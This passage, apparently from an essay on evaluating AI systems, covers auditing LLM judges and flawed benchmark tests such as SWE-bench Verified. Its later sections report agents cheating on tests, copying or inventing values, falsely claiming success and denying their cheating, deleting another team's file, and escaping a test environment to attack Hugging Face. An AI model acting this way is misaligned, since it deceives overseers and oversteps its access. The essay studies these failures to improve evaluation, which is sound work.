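- **Specificity** is the share of bad answers that it fails: 50/80, or 0.625.

This judge rarely fails good answers but passes 37.5% of bad ones, which is worrying if it is used to decide whether a system is safe to release.

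Many published audits report only how often the judge agreed with people. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to decide whether passages retrieved from an author's works supported an answer, and people agreed with it 88.4% of the time. But the judge accepted only 2% to 20% of the passages, depending on the system that retrieved them. If the audited passages had a similar mix, a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with people at least about 80% of the time.

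### Correcting the pass rate of a new batch

Now suppose the same judge passes 80% of a new batch of answers. Its passes include good answers that it recognised and bad answers that it let through. If θ is the share of answers that people would pass, the judge's pass rate p is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

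Here the correction gives (0.80 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.917 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.425/0.542, or about 0.785. Rogan and Gladen published it for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

The correction is small because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. The judge wrongly passes about 8% of the batch and wrongly fails about 6.5%. If it had passed only half the batch, the correction would have lowered the pass rate from 0.50 to 0.23.

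In the audit, the judge's pass rate was 10 points higher than people's. A simpler correction subtracts those 10 points, which gives 0.70. This is correct if the new batch has the same share of good answers as the audited sample. Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if that share has changed, but the first formula still works as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### How many labels are enough

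Two hundred human labels leave a lot of uncertainty. The specificity is estimated from only the 80 answers that people marked as failing, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.72. If the new batch contains 1,000 answers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval of about 0.69 to 0.89 for the corrected pass rate. Even if the judge graded a million more answers, the interval would narrow only to about 0.71 to 0.88, because most of the uncertainty comes from the audit. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many human labels.

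Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1. But the corrected pass rate in that example is zero, so the judge's mistakes on good answers don't matter. Most audits will need more labels for the same precision.

People could also label 200 answers from the new batch without using the judge. If they passed 78.5%, the interval would be about 0.73 to 0.84. That is narrower than the interval obtained with the judge after an audit of the same size, so this judge isn't worth using for a single batch.

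Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate an audited judge must be to beat the same number of human labels, assuming it can grade unlimited answers. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even in the most favourable case. They tested seven judge models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

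The evaluator can also apply the error rates from the audit to later batches without paying for more labels, but only if those rates stay the same.

### When the correction fails

Statisticians call the denominator of the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, Youden's J. In the example it is 0.54. A judge that passes bad answers as often as good ones has a J of zero, and no formula can recover the true pass rate from its verdicts. When J is close to zero, dividing by it greatly magnifies small errors in the corrected rate.

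The correction can also give an impossible result. If the judge passed 30% of a batch, the formula would give −0.14. A judge that passes 37.5% of bad answers should pass more than 30% of a batch even if every answer is bad, so either its error rates have changed or the audit's estimates of them were inaccurate.

A failed correction is more dangerous when the result is believable. Suppose a new system writes persuasive wrong answers, and the judge passes 60% of them instead of 37.5%. If the system's true pass rate is 70%, the judge will pass 82% of its answers, and correcting with the old error rates will still give 82%. The system will then rank above one whose true pass rate is 78.5%.

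*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key, so their true accuracy was known. Mistral Large judged the answers, and its J was 0.38 on Qwen's but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
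|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the result much worse than not correcting them. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from people's labels of a model's own answers and adjusts them using the judge's verdicts, which get less weight when the judge is poor. It was the only method that clearly put Gemma ahead, but it made the lead three times too large.

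A comparison can fail even when the judge seems equally good on both models. On mathematics questions, Gemma was ahead by only 0.3 points, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval excluded zero.

Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model being compared, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when these look bad. This requires labels for every model, so reusing an audit saves much less.

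### When a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that answer financial questions with data tools. Cao, Li and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and audited three of its criteria. Six people worked in pairs, and each pair scored the overall quality of ten answers from one model on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them.

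On this criterion, people's agreement with each other was 0.567 (Krippendorff's alpha), and the judge's agreement with the average of each pair was 0.720 (a weighted kappa). These figures don't show that the judge was better than a person. The comparison is rough because the coefficients differ, and the averaging is a bigger problem.

If one person scores an answer 4 and another scores it 2, a judge that scores it 3 matches their average exactly, although neither person chose that score. The people in FinTrace did differ in strictness. One member of a pair averaged 3.20 and the other 2.40 on the same ten answers. Cao and colleagues give this explanation themselves and don't claim that the judge outperformed people.

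A third person would also have agreed more with the two people's average than with either person alone. Suppose each person's score is a shared opinion plus an independent error. If the shared opinion has a variance of 1, an agreement of 0.567 between two people implies an error variance of about 0.76 for each. Averaging their scores halves this to 0.38. A third person who is no better than the other two, with the same error variance, would then agree with the average at about 2/(1.76 + 1.38), or 0.64.

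So 0.64 is a fairer comparison for the judge's 0.720, and with only 30 answers the remaining difference could easily be chance. On the other two criteria, the judge agreed with the average less than people agreed with each other: 0.631 against 0.709 for whether the agent's tool calls were relevant, and 0.857 against 0.979 for whether they followed a logical order.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, explicitly warns against reading such results as a win for the judge. Evaluators can avoid the problem by comparing the judge with one person at a time. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) did this with six people and got a kappa of 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between people.

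*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, compared a panel of judge models with three experts. It left out each expert in turn and measured how close that expert and the panel each came to the average of the other two. The panel came at least as close as every expert. The comparison is fair, and it supports using the panel to predict such experts' average judgment.

A judge model's agreement with a panel of people doesn't show that the panel is right where it differs from an expert. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that several judge models agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other (up to 0.813, compared with 0.801). The paper suggests that the models may avoid mistakes that individuals make, or that they may miss subtleties that lead careful people to disagree. Agreement figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

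### Reliability without labels

Because human labels are expensive, some evaluators use statistics from educational testing that don't require labels. Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that these statistics can describe the answers being graded rather than the judge.

KR-20 is a statistic that measures whether answers that meet one item on a checklist tend to meet the others. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions so that the correct verdict on every checklist item was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them and returned usable verdicts for 180. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

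A perfect judge would have scored almost the same, so the first number alone doesn't show that the judge was unreliable. KR-20 is low when all the answers are about equally good, however accurate the judge is. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

The other two statistics can be mistaken for the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. For the error-free verdicts, the dependability index was between 0.54 and 0.68, depending on the pass mark, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.85. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer would still pass with a different sample of checklist items, so it describes the checklist rather than the judge's accuracy.

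Zhu proposes calculating any such statistic on correct labels as well, to see what a perfect judge would get. But an evaluator with correct labels can measure the judge's mistakes directly. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. These error rates are much more useful than a reliability of 0.52 because they show that the judge is too generous.

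### Judging what a speaker meant

Audits are harder when the task is to interpret what someone meant. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the interpretations, and three people rated each one in a sample of 60.

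A model described an interviewer as astonished after the interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot". People gave this description 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it included information that was "not explicitly stated". Another model wrote that a teacher was describing extensive experience, when the quoted remark was little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay". People gave this 2.22 and the judge gave it 5.

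Han and colleagues conclude that the judge rewards literal wording while people reward insight into what the speaker meant. But their instructions differed: the judge's definition of faithfulness penalised unsupported information, while the people's rubric rewarded attention to implied meaning. A judge that marked down "astonished" was arguably following its instructions. The high score for the teacher's supposed experience is harder to justify on those grounds. These were also among the largest disagreements in the sample, so they illustrate what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does.

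The judge did somewhat better at comparing whole models. The judge and the people put the same two models at the bottom, but the judge ranked the people's favourite, GPT-5.1, third. Han and colleagues suggest using judge models to eliminate weak candidates before people compare the rest. That is sensible, but the comparison covered only five models, and one of the bottom two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, which is an easy fault to spot.

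### When the auditors disagree or change their minds

An audit treats people's labels as correct, but experts may not agree on them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight factors. Despite a shared rubric and similar training, their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum. Interviews showed that each psychiatrist applied a coherent but different clinical philosophy, so averaging their ratings would produce a standard that none of them holds.

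The choice of human auditor can change the conclusion about a judge model. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, two clinicians labelled the same 50 responses, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.47. All four judge models were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the evidence of leniency was weaker when they were compared with the other clinician.

Reporting the judge's agreement with each expert is more informative than reporting its agreement with a consensus. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an ambiguous item can have several correct ratings, so an audit that allows only one correct label per item counts some reasonable verdicts as errors. Reviewers could instead mark every rating they would accept.

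People also change their criteria as they grade. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them define those criteria. For example, a grader may not think of penalising needless apologies until she has already passed many outputs that contain them.

Later studies found the same among specialists. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made their criteria more specific as they reviewed the rubric and compared a chatbot's outputs with a judge's scores. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) compares ratings of research ideas from two periods. It warns that a system tuned to people's earlier standards may seem to improve only because those standards are outdated.

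Before the main audit, reviewers can settle the rubric on a pilot sample. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), four legal experts independently labelled three court decisions, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. They repeated this with four, then two, then three more decisions. The audit should exclude the pilot items and any answers that developers used to adjust the judge's prompt, because the judge will agree with people unusually well on those.

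Human audits take a lot of expert time. If three experts each spend five minutes on each of 200 answers, the audit takes 50 hours, and separate audits of ten systems take 500. Namazov and colleagues note that expert analysis doesn't scale, and their main evaluation used one expert and ten cases. This workload supports premise 5 of the argument for deterministic scores, that external support is less complete or takes more work to obtain than reasons that come with the score.

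### From an error rate to a single verdict

A good audit estimates how often the judge is wrong on answers like those in the sample. In the worked example, 10 of the judge's 60 fail verdicts were wrong, or 17%. In the new batch, which contains more good answers, about a third of its fail verdicts would be wrong. Judge models' rejections of Lean translations similarly became less reliable once the translations improved.

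Errors may also be concentrated in a few checklist items. Zhu found 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts, and 25 of them were on five of the 130 items. Each item had about 14 verdicts, so the judge was wrong about 36% of the time on those five and 3.5% of the time on the rest. The overall error rate of 4.72% doesn't describe either group well.

Usami and colleagues report a similar problem in a test of 485 comparisons. One judge met their overall standard for choosing the better answer. But 154 of the comparisons tested whether an answer followed precise instructions, and the judge chose the better answer in only 58 of those. This was under the stricter of two prompts, with ties counted as misses. An evaluator can look for such weak spots by reporting results for each type of task, though a sample of 200 may leave too few comparisons of each type.

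An audit can't establish whether any particular verdict was one of the mistakes, so a contested answer still needs a person to grade it.

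## When an exact and traceable score is wrong

A team that contests a deterministic score can look up the rule under which it lost the point, but the rule may be wrong. Premise 2 of the argument, that a deterministic and traceable metric gives reasons to trust every score, does not account for this.

### Errors that repeat exactly

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish random errors, which vary between repeated measurements, from systematic errors, which don't. A deterministic metric gives the same score every time it is run on a recorded output, so any errors are systematic and rerunning the metric won't reveal them.

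Suppose a coding benchmark has 100 tasks, and the tests for ten of them reject correct solutions because they require a function name that the task description never mentions. A perfect system scores 90 on every run, so averaging a thousand runs doesn't correct the score. Anyone can trace each of the ten missing points to a line of code.

If the faulty tests affected all systems equally, the ranking would still be right. A system that can solve 80% of the tasks would score about 72, well below the perfect system's 90. But suppose another system learned the required function names from public code during training. It solves only 84 of the 90 sound tasks but passes all ten faulty ones, so it scores 94 and ranks above the perfect system.

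*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a valid judge model, and both also apply to a scoring program. The verdict must stay the same after an edit that doesn't change the correct verdict, and it must change after an edit that does. The ten faulty tests violate the first condition, because renaming a function turns a pass into a fail. A test that accepts broken code violates the second.

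### What audits of SWE-bench Verified found

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real Python bug reports, has faulty tests of both kinds. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's re-examination of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

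In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. In one task, a program that draws diagrams of code has to take Python's type hints into account. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description doesn't mention, so a working solution without a function of that name fails before the tests check what it does. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One task came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the task description covered only one.

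The 59.4% comes from problems OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, it amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted the original fixes. Their acceptance is good evidence that those fixes work, but it doesn't show that the tests would accept other working fixes.

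OpenAI describes the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. A system that failed all 82 could score at most 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and stopped reporting scores on it.

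That audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass. Other researchers have looked for such tests. The benchmark normally runs only the test files that the original fix changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on patches from three tools and found that 7.8% of the patches that had passed were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) added new tests and corrected the program that reads the test results. It identified 169 patches that the benchmark had wrongly passed, and 11 of the 45 rankings changed.

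Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found many more. They had a language model write plausible but wrong fixes, and then write tests to catch the ones that the existing tests had missed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the top 30 agents. The leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and fell to fifth place.

In one of the examples, an agent had to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, and the original test tried only passwords that were already text. When Yu and colleagues also tried a password of another type, such as a whole number, 25 patches that had passed the original test failed.

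Some of their new tests may be too strict. One checks passwords of other types, which the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention, so a developer could object that nobody asked for this. They tried to make the tests accept alternative correct fixes, but they relied on votes from three language models to decide whether each altered fix was still correct, so these deterministic tests rest partly on models' judgments.

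Small differences at the top of the leaderboard mean little even if one accepts the tests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined 29 differences between neighbouring ranks and found too little evidence for any of them.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Models' scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%.

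### Whether a recorded pass deserves to count

Even a sound test checks only the final result, and an agent can reach the right result without doing the work. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined the passing results on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that programs grade against experts' answers. They ran five agents on 108 tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

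They then applied four checks to the recorded passes. The stability check required new attempts, so the combined result covers the 50 tasks that all five agents repeated five times. The benchmark had recorded 84 passes on those tasks. Sediqin and colleagues also applied the checks to 180 passes on Terminal-Bench, using public runs from a partly different set of five models. A pass can fail several checks, so the failures add up to more than the number of rejected passes:

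| Check | Question | Failures, Agents' Last Exam (84 passes) | Failures, Terminal-Bench (180 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-grading | Does the benchmark's own grader confirm the pass when it scores the saved output again? | 34 | 24 |
| Provenance | Did the agent compute or properly look up the values in its answer? | 31 | 19 |
| Honesty | Is the agent's final report free of serious false claims of success? | 7 | 12 |
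| Stability | Do five attempts all end in the same band (pass, partial or fail)? | 20 | 68 |
| **Passes that cleared all four** | | **19 (22.6%)** | **76 (42.2%)** |

On Agents' Last Exam, re-grading rejected the most passes, and the provenance check rejected nearly as many. On Terminal-Bench, stability was by far the most common problem, and Claude Fable 5.1 failed the stability check on 21 of its 43 passes. When Sediqin and colleagues added three newer agents to the study of Agents' Last Exam, the overall share of passes that cleared every check hardly changed (29 of 133).

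These results don't mean that 77% of the passes on Agents' Last Exam were wrong. Ten of the 34 re-grading failures involved graders that can't run outside their original environment, and one more pass couldn't be verified for another reason. In nine of the 31 provenance failures, the check was inconclusive. A pass that fails the stability check may also be a correct record of one attempt, but it doesn't show that the agent can do the task reliably.

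The remaining 23 passes became fails when the benchmark's own grader scored the saved output again. This is surprising, because the graders gave identical results when Sediqin and colleagues ran them five times on the same output. The cause probably lies outside the scoring rules, perhaps in files or software present during the original run but not the re-grading. If so, an outsider with the rules and the saved output may still be unable to recompute the score.

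The provenance check found 22 passes in which the agent had copied or made up a value it was supposed to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for ten of them. In one task about genetic variants, it copied the answer from the prompt, although the task required computing it. The grader gave it full marks because the value was correct. In five repeats of the task, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks three times and zero twice. GroundEval's trajectory score is meant to catch passes like this one.

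By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed a task on pricing stock options, and all 60 values in its answer came from code it had run or files it had read. It also got full marks in all five repeats.

The checks also have faults. A judge model, GPT-5.5, decides unclear provenance cases by a majority of three votes. Sediqin and colleagues reviewed by hand all 63 provenance violations the check found for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and agreed with every one. But an agent can avoid detection by putting an invented number into a program and running it. When the researchers planted correct values in runs the check had cleared, it flagged 36 of the 38 that had no visible source, but only 2 of the 45 that a script had written.

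The stability rule checks only whether repeat runs of a task agree with one another. Gemini passed one task with full marks and then scored zero in all five repeats, so the rule classified the task as stable, and this pass is among the 19 that cleared every check. Sediqin and colleagues report this flaw and note that a stricter rule would leave 18.

Sediqin and colleagues emphasise that re-grading and stability, which they call deterministic, were enough to reject 50 of the 65 failed passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 104 on Terminal-Bench. However, re-grading also uses a language model to classify each condition in a grader by severity. The model's three votes were unanimous for 94% of the conditions, so using it probably made little difference.

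### Agents that cheat

The published rules that help a developer find out why a system lost points can also help an agent win points without doing the work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated. Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it.

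The security company Gray Swan published figures on how often agents cheat in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported from the same tests:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
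|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval is wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its position relative to nearby models is uncertain, but the difference between 4% and 50% is clear. The rates also don't measure the share of benchmark passes that are undeserved, because Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, for example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

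Better models don't necessarily stop cheating. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

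Evaluators usually rely on people or judge models to detect cheating. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. Sediqin and colleagues cite a study that tested whether judge models could detect agents' false claims of success. The judges tended to accept claims made in confident language, and none of the setups scored above 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can record whether an agent takes one. This makes detection exact for the planted shortcuts, though an agent may find others.

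Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder to prepare for them. Gray Swan does this, and OpenAI now favours privately written benchmarks. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from recomputing the scores. An evaluator could publish the scoring program and release old tasks after replacing them. Outsiders could then examine past scores, but they would still have to trust the current ones.

Judge models don't remove the incentive to cheat, since answers can also satisfy the wording of a rubric while defeating its purpose.

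### When a rule measures something easier

Unit tests at least run the code they are scoring. For open-ended text, evaluators often can't write down what they want as a rule, so they measure something easier. Word overlap is the most familiar example. Suppose the reference answer is "The drug is safe for children under five", and a program computes F1 from the words that each answer shares with it:

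| Answer | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is not safe for children under five | 8 | 8/9 | 8/8 | 0.94 |
| Young children can take it without risk | 1 | 1/7 | 1/8 | 0.13 |

The dangerous answer scores seven times as high as the good one. The metric fails both of Chen and colleagues' conditions, because adding "not" hardly changes the score and a reasonable paraphrase reduces it almost to zero. Cases like this help explain why word-overlap scores have tended to agree only weakly with people's ratings of open-ended text.

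Almost any current judge model would detect that the first answer contradicts the reference. This is the best argument for judge models, because a less consistent procedure that responds to an answer's meaning can be more valid than an exact one that counts its words.

OpenAI seems to accept that some work needs this kind of judgment. In GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, trained human reviewers grade each solution as a whole. The company says this takes a lot of resources but is increasingly necessary.

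### Whether judge models are valid

Judge models may not be valid either. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted them before anyone had established their validity. Early studies relied mainly on convergent validity, meaning that a new measure agrees with an accepted one. The accepted measure was usually a set of human ratings, so the argument depends on how good those ratings are.

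A correlation between human scores and a judge model's scores means less if the people and the model were given different instructions. This has happened with SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries. Its human raters compared five summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5. Later studies had judge models score summaries one at a time or in pairs, with scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One prompt didn't define fluency, and another described a poor score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

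Agreement with people is also just one kind of evidence for validity. A measure should cover all the relevant parts of a quality (content validity), and its scores shouldn't depend on some other quality (discriminant validity). Chehbouni and colleagues cite findings that judge models often confuse fluency with relevance. A judge that did this might still agree well with people on summaries that are either both fluent and relevant or neither.

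Chen and colleagues tested validity more directly by editing scientific claims and asking judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Suppose a study supports the claim that a method "may improve forecasts in this basin." Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim's scope, and changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves" makes it stronger. Human annotators decided whether each edit changed the correct verdict, so the researchers weren't using one language model to check another.

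Chen and colleagues tested seven judge models in four subject areas. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't have affected it, but changed it after only 31.9% of those that should have. A test that looked only for irrelevant influences, such as length or formatting, would have made these judges look excellent. Chen and colleagues compare a judge like this to a thermometer stuck at one reading. All seven judges were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened than when it had been made more confident, by an average of 12 percentage points.

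The 31.9% depends partly on a cut-off. The judges graded each claim on a scale, and the researchers chose the point at which a grade became a different verdict. A judge that lowered its grade after an edit without crossing the cut-off would count as failing to respond. The test also covers only exaggeration in scientific claims, so the same judges could do much better at detecting, say, a wrong date.

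Existing sets of human labels may be too easy to expose this weakness. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that use only surface features of the text, such as its length, and these reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Good answers may be longer or better organised, so this doesn't prove the votes were wrong. But a judge could agree with people fairly often without assessing whether an answer is correct.

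Attempts to fix the problem can reverse it. RewardBench, another of these datasets, was built so that the better answer in certain pairs was never longer than the worse one. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time.

### Examining a rule and sampling a judge

Deterministic metrics and judge models both need outside checks. A defender of deterministic scores can still make the narrower claim that an evaluator can examine a rule once and know how it will score every output, but can only sample a judge model's verdicts.

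When a scoring rule is simple, an evaluator can predict which solutions it will fail by reading it. For example, a line of test code that imports get_annotation will fail every solution without a function of that name, including solutions nobody has written yet. An evaluator can't predict a judge model's scores this way by reading its prompt, and has to rely on an audit instead.

But examining a rule once may not be enough. Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, yet OpenAI's later audit found faults in 82 of them. The later reviewers knew where to look because they started from problems that a strong model kept failing. Yu and colleagues found weak tests by writing wrong solutions and seeing which ones passed. In both cases, the rules were already available, but people needed to see how they scored actual outputs. New agents will produce outputs that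 nobody has considered, so evaluators will have to examine the rules again.

A benchmark also contains many rules. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has separate tests for each of its 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems in the audit, for a total of more than 800 reviews. If three experts each grade 200 answers to audit a judge model, the total is 600. Validating a deterministic metric can therefore take as much work as validating a judge, or more.

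Reviewers may disagree about which rules are faulty. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's AI-assisted review classified 200 tasks as broken, while the human engineers classified 249 as broken. OpenAI expects AI agents to make such audits easier, and it is probably right. The evaluator would then rely on models' judgments to establish that a deterministic metric is sound.

Once someone has found a fault, it is easier to correct in a deterministic test than in a judge model. An evaluator who has saved the submitted solutions can list every one that failed because get_annotation was missing, correct the test, and rescore them all. If an audit shows that a judge model is too lenient, the evaluator still doesn't know which passes to withdraw. Rewriting the judge's prompt might help, but it could also change correct verdicts, and the evaluator would need to check another sample to find out.
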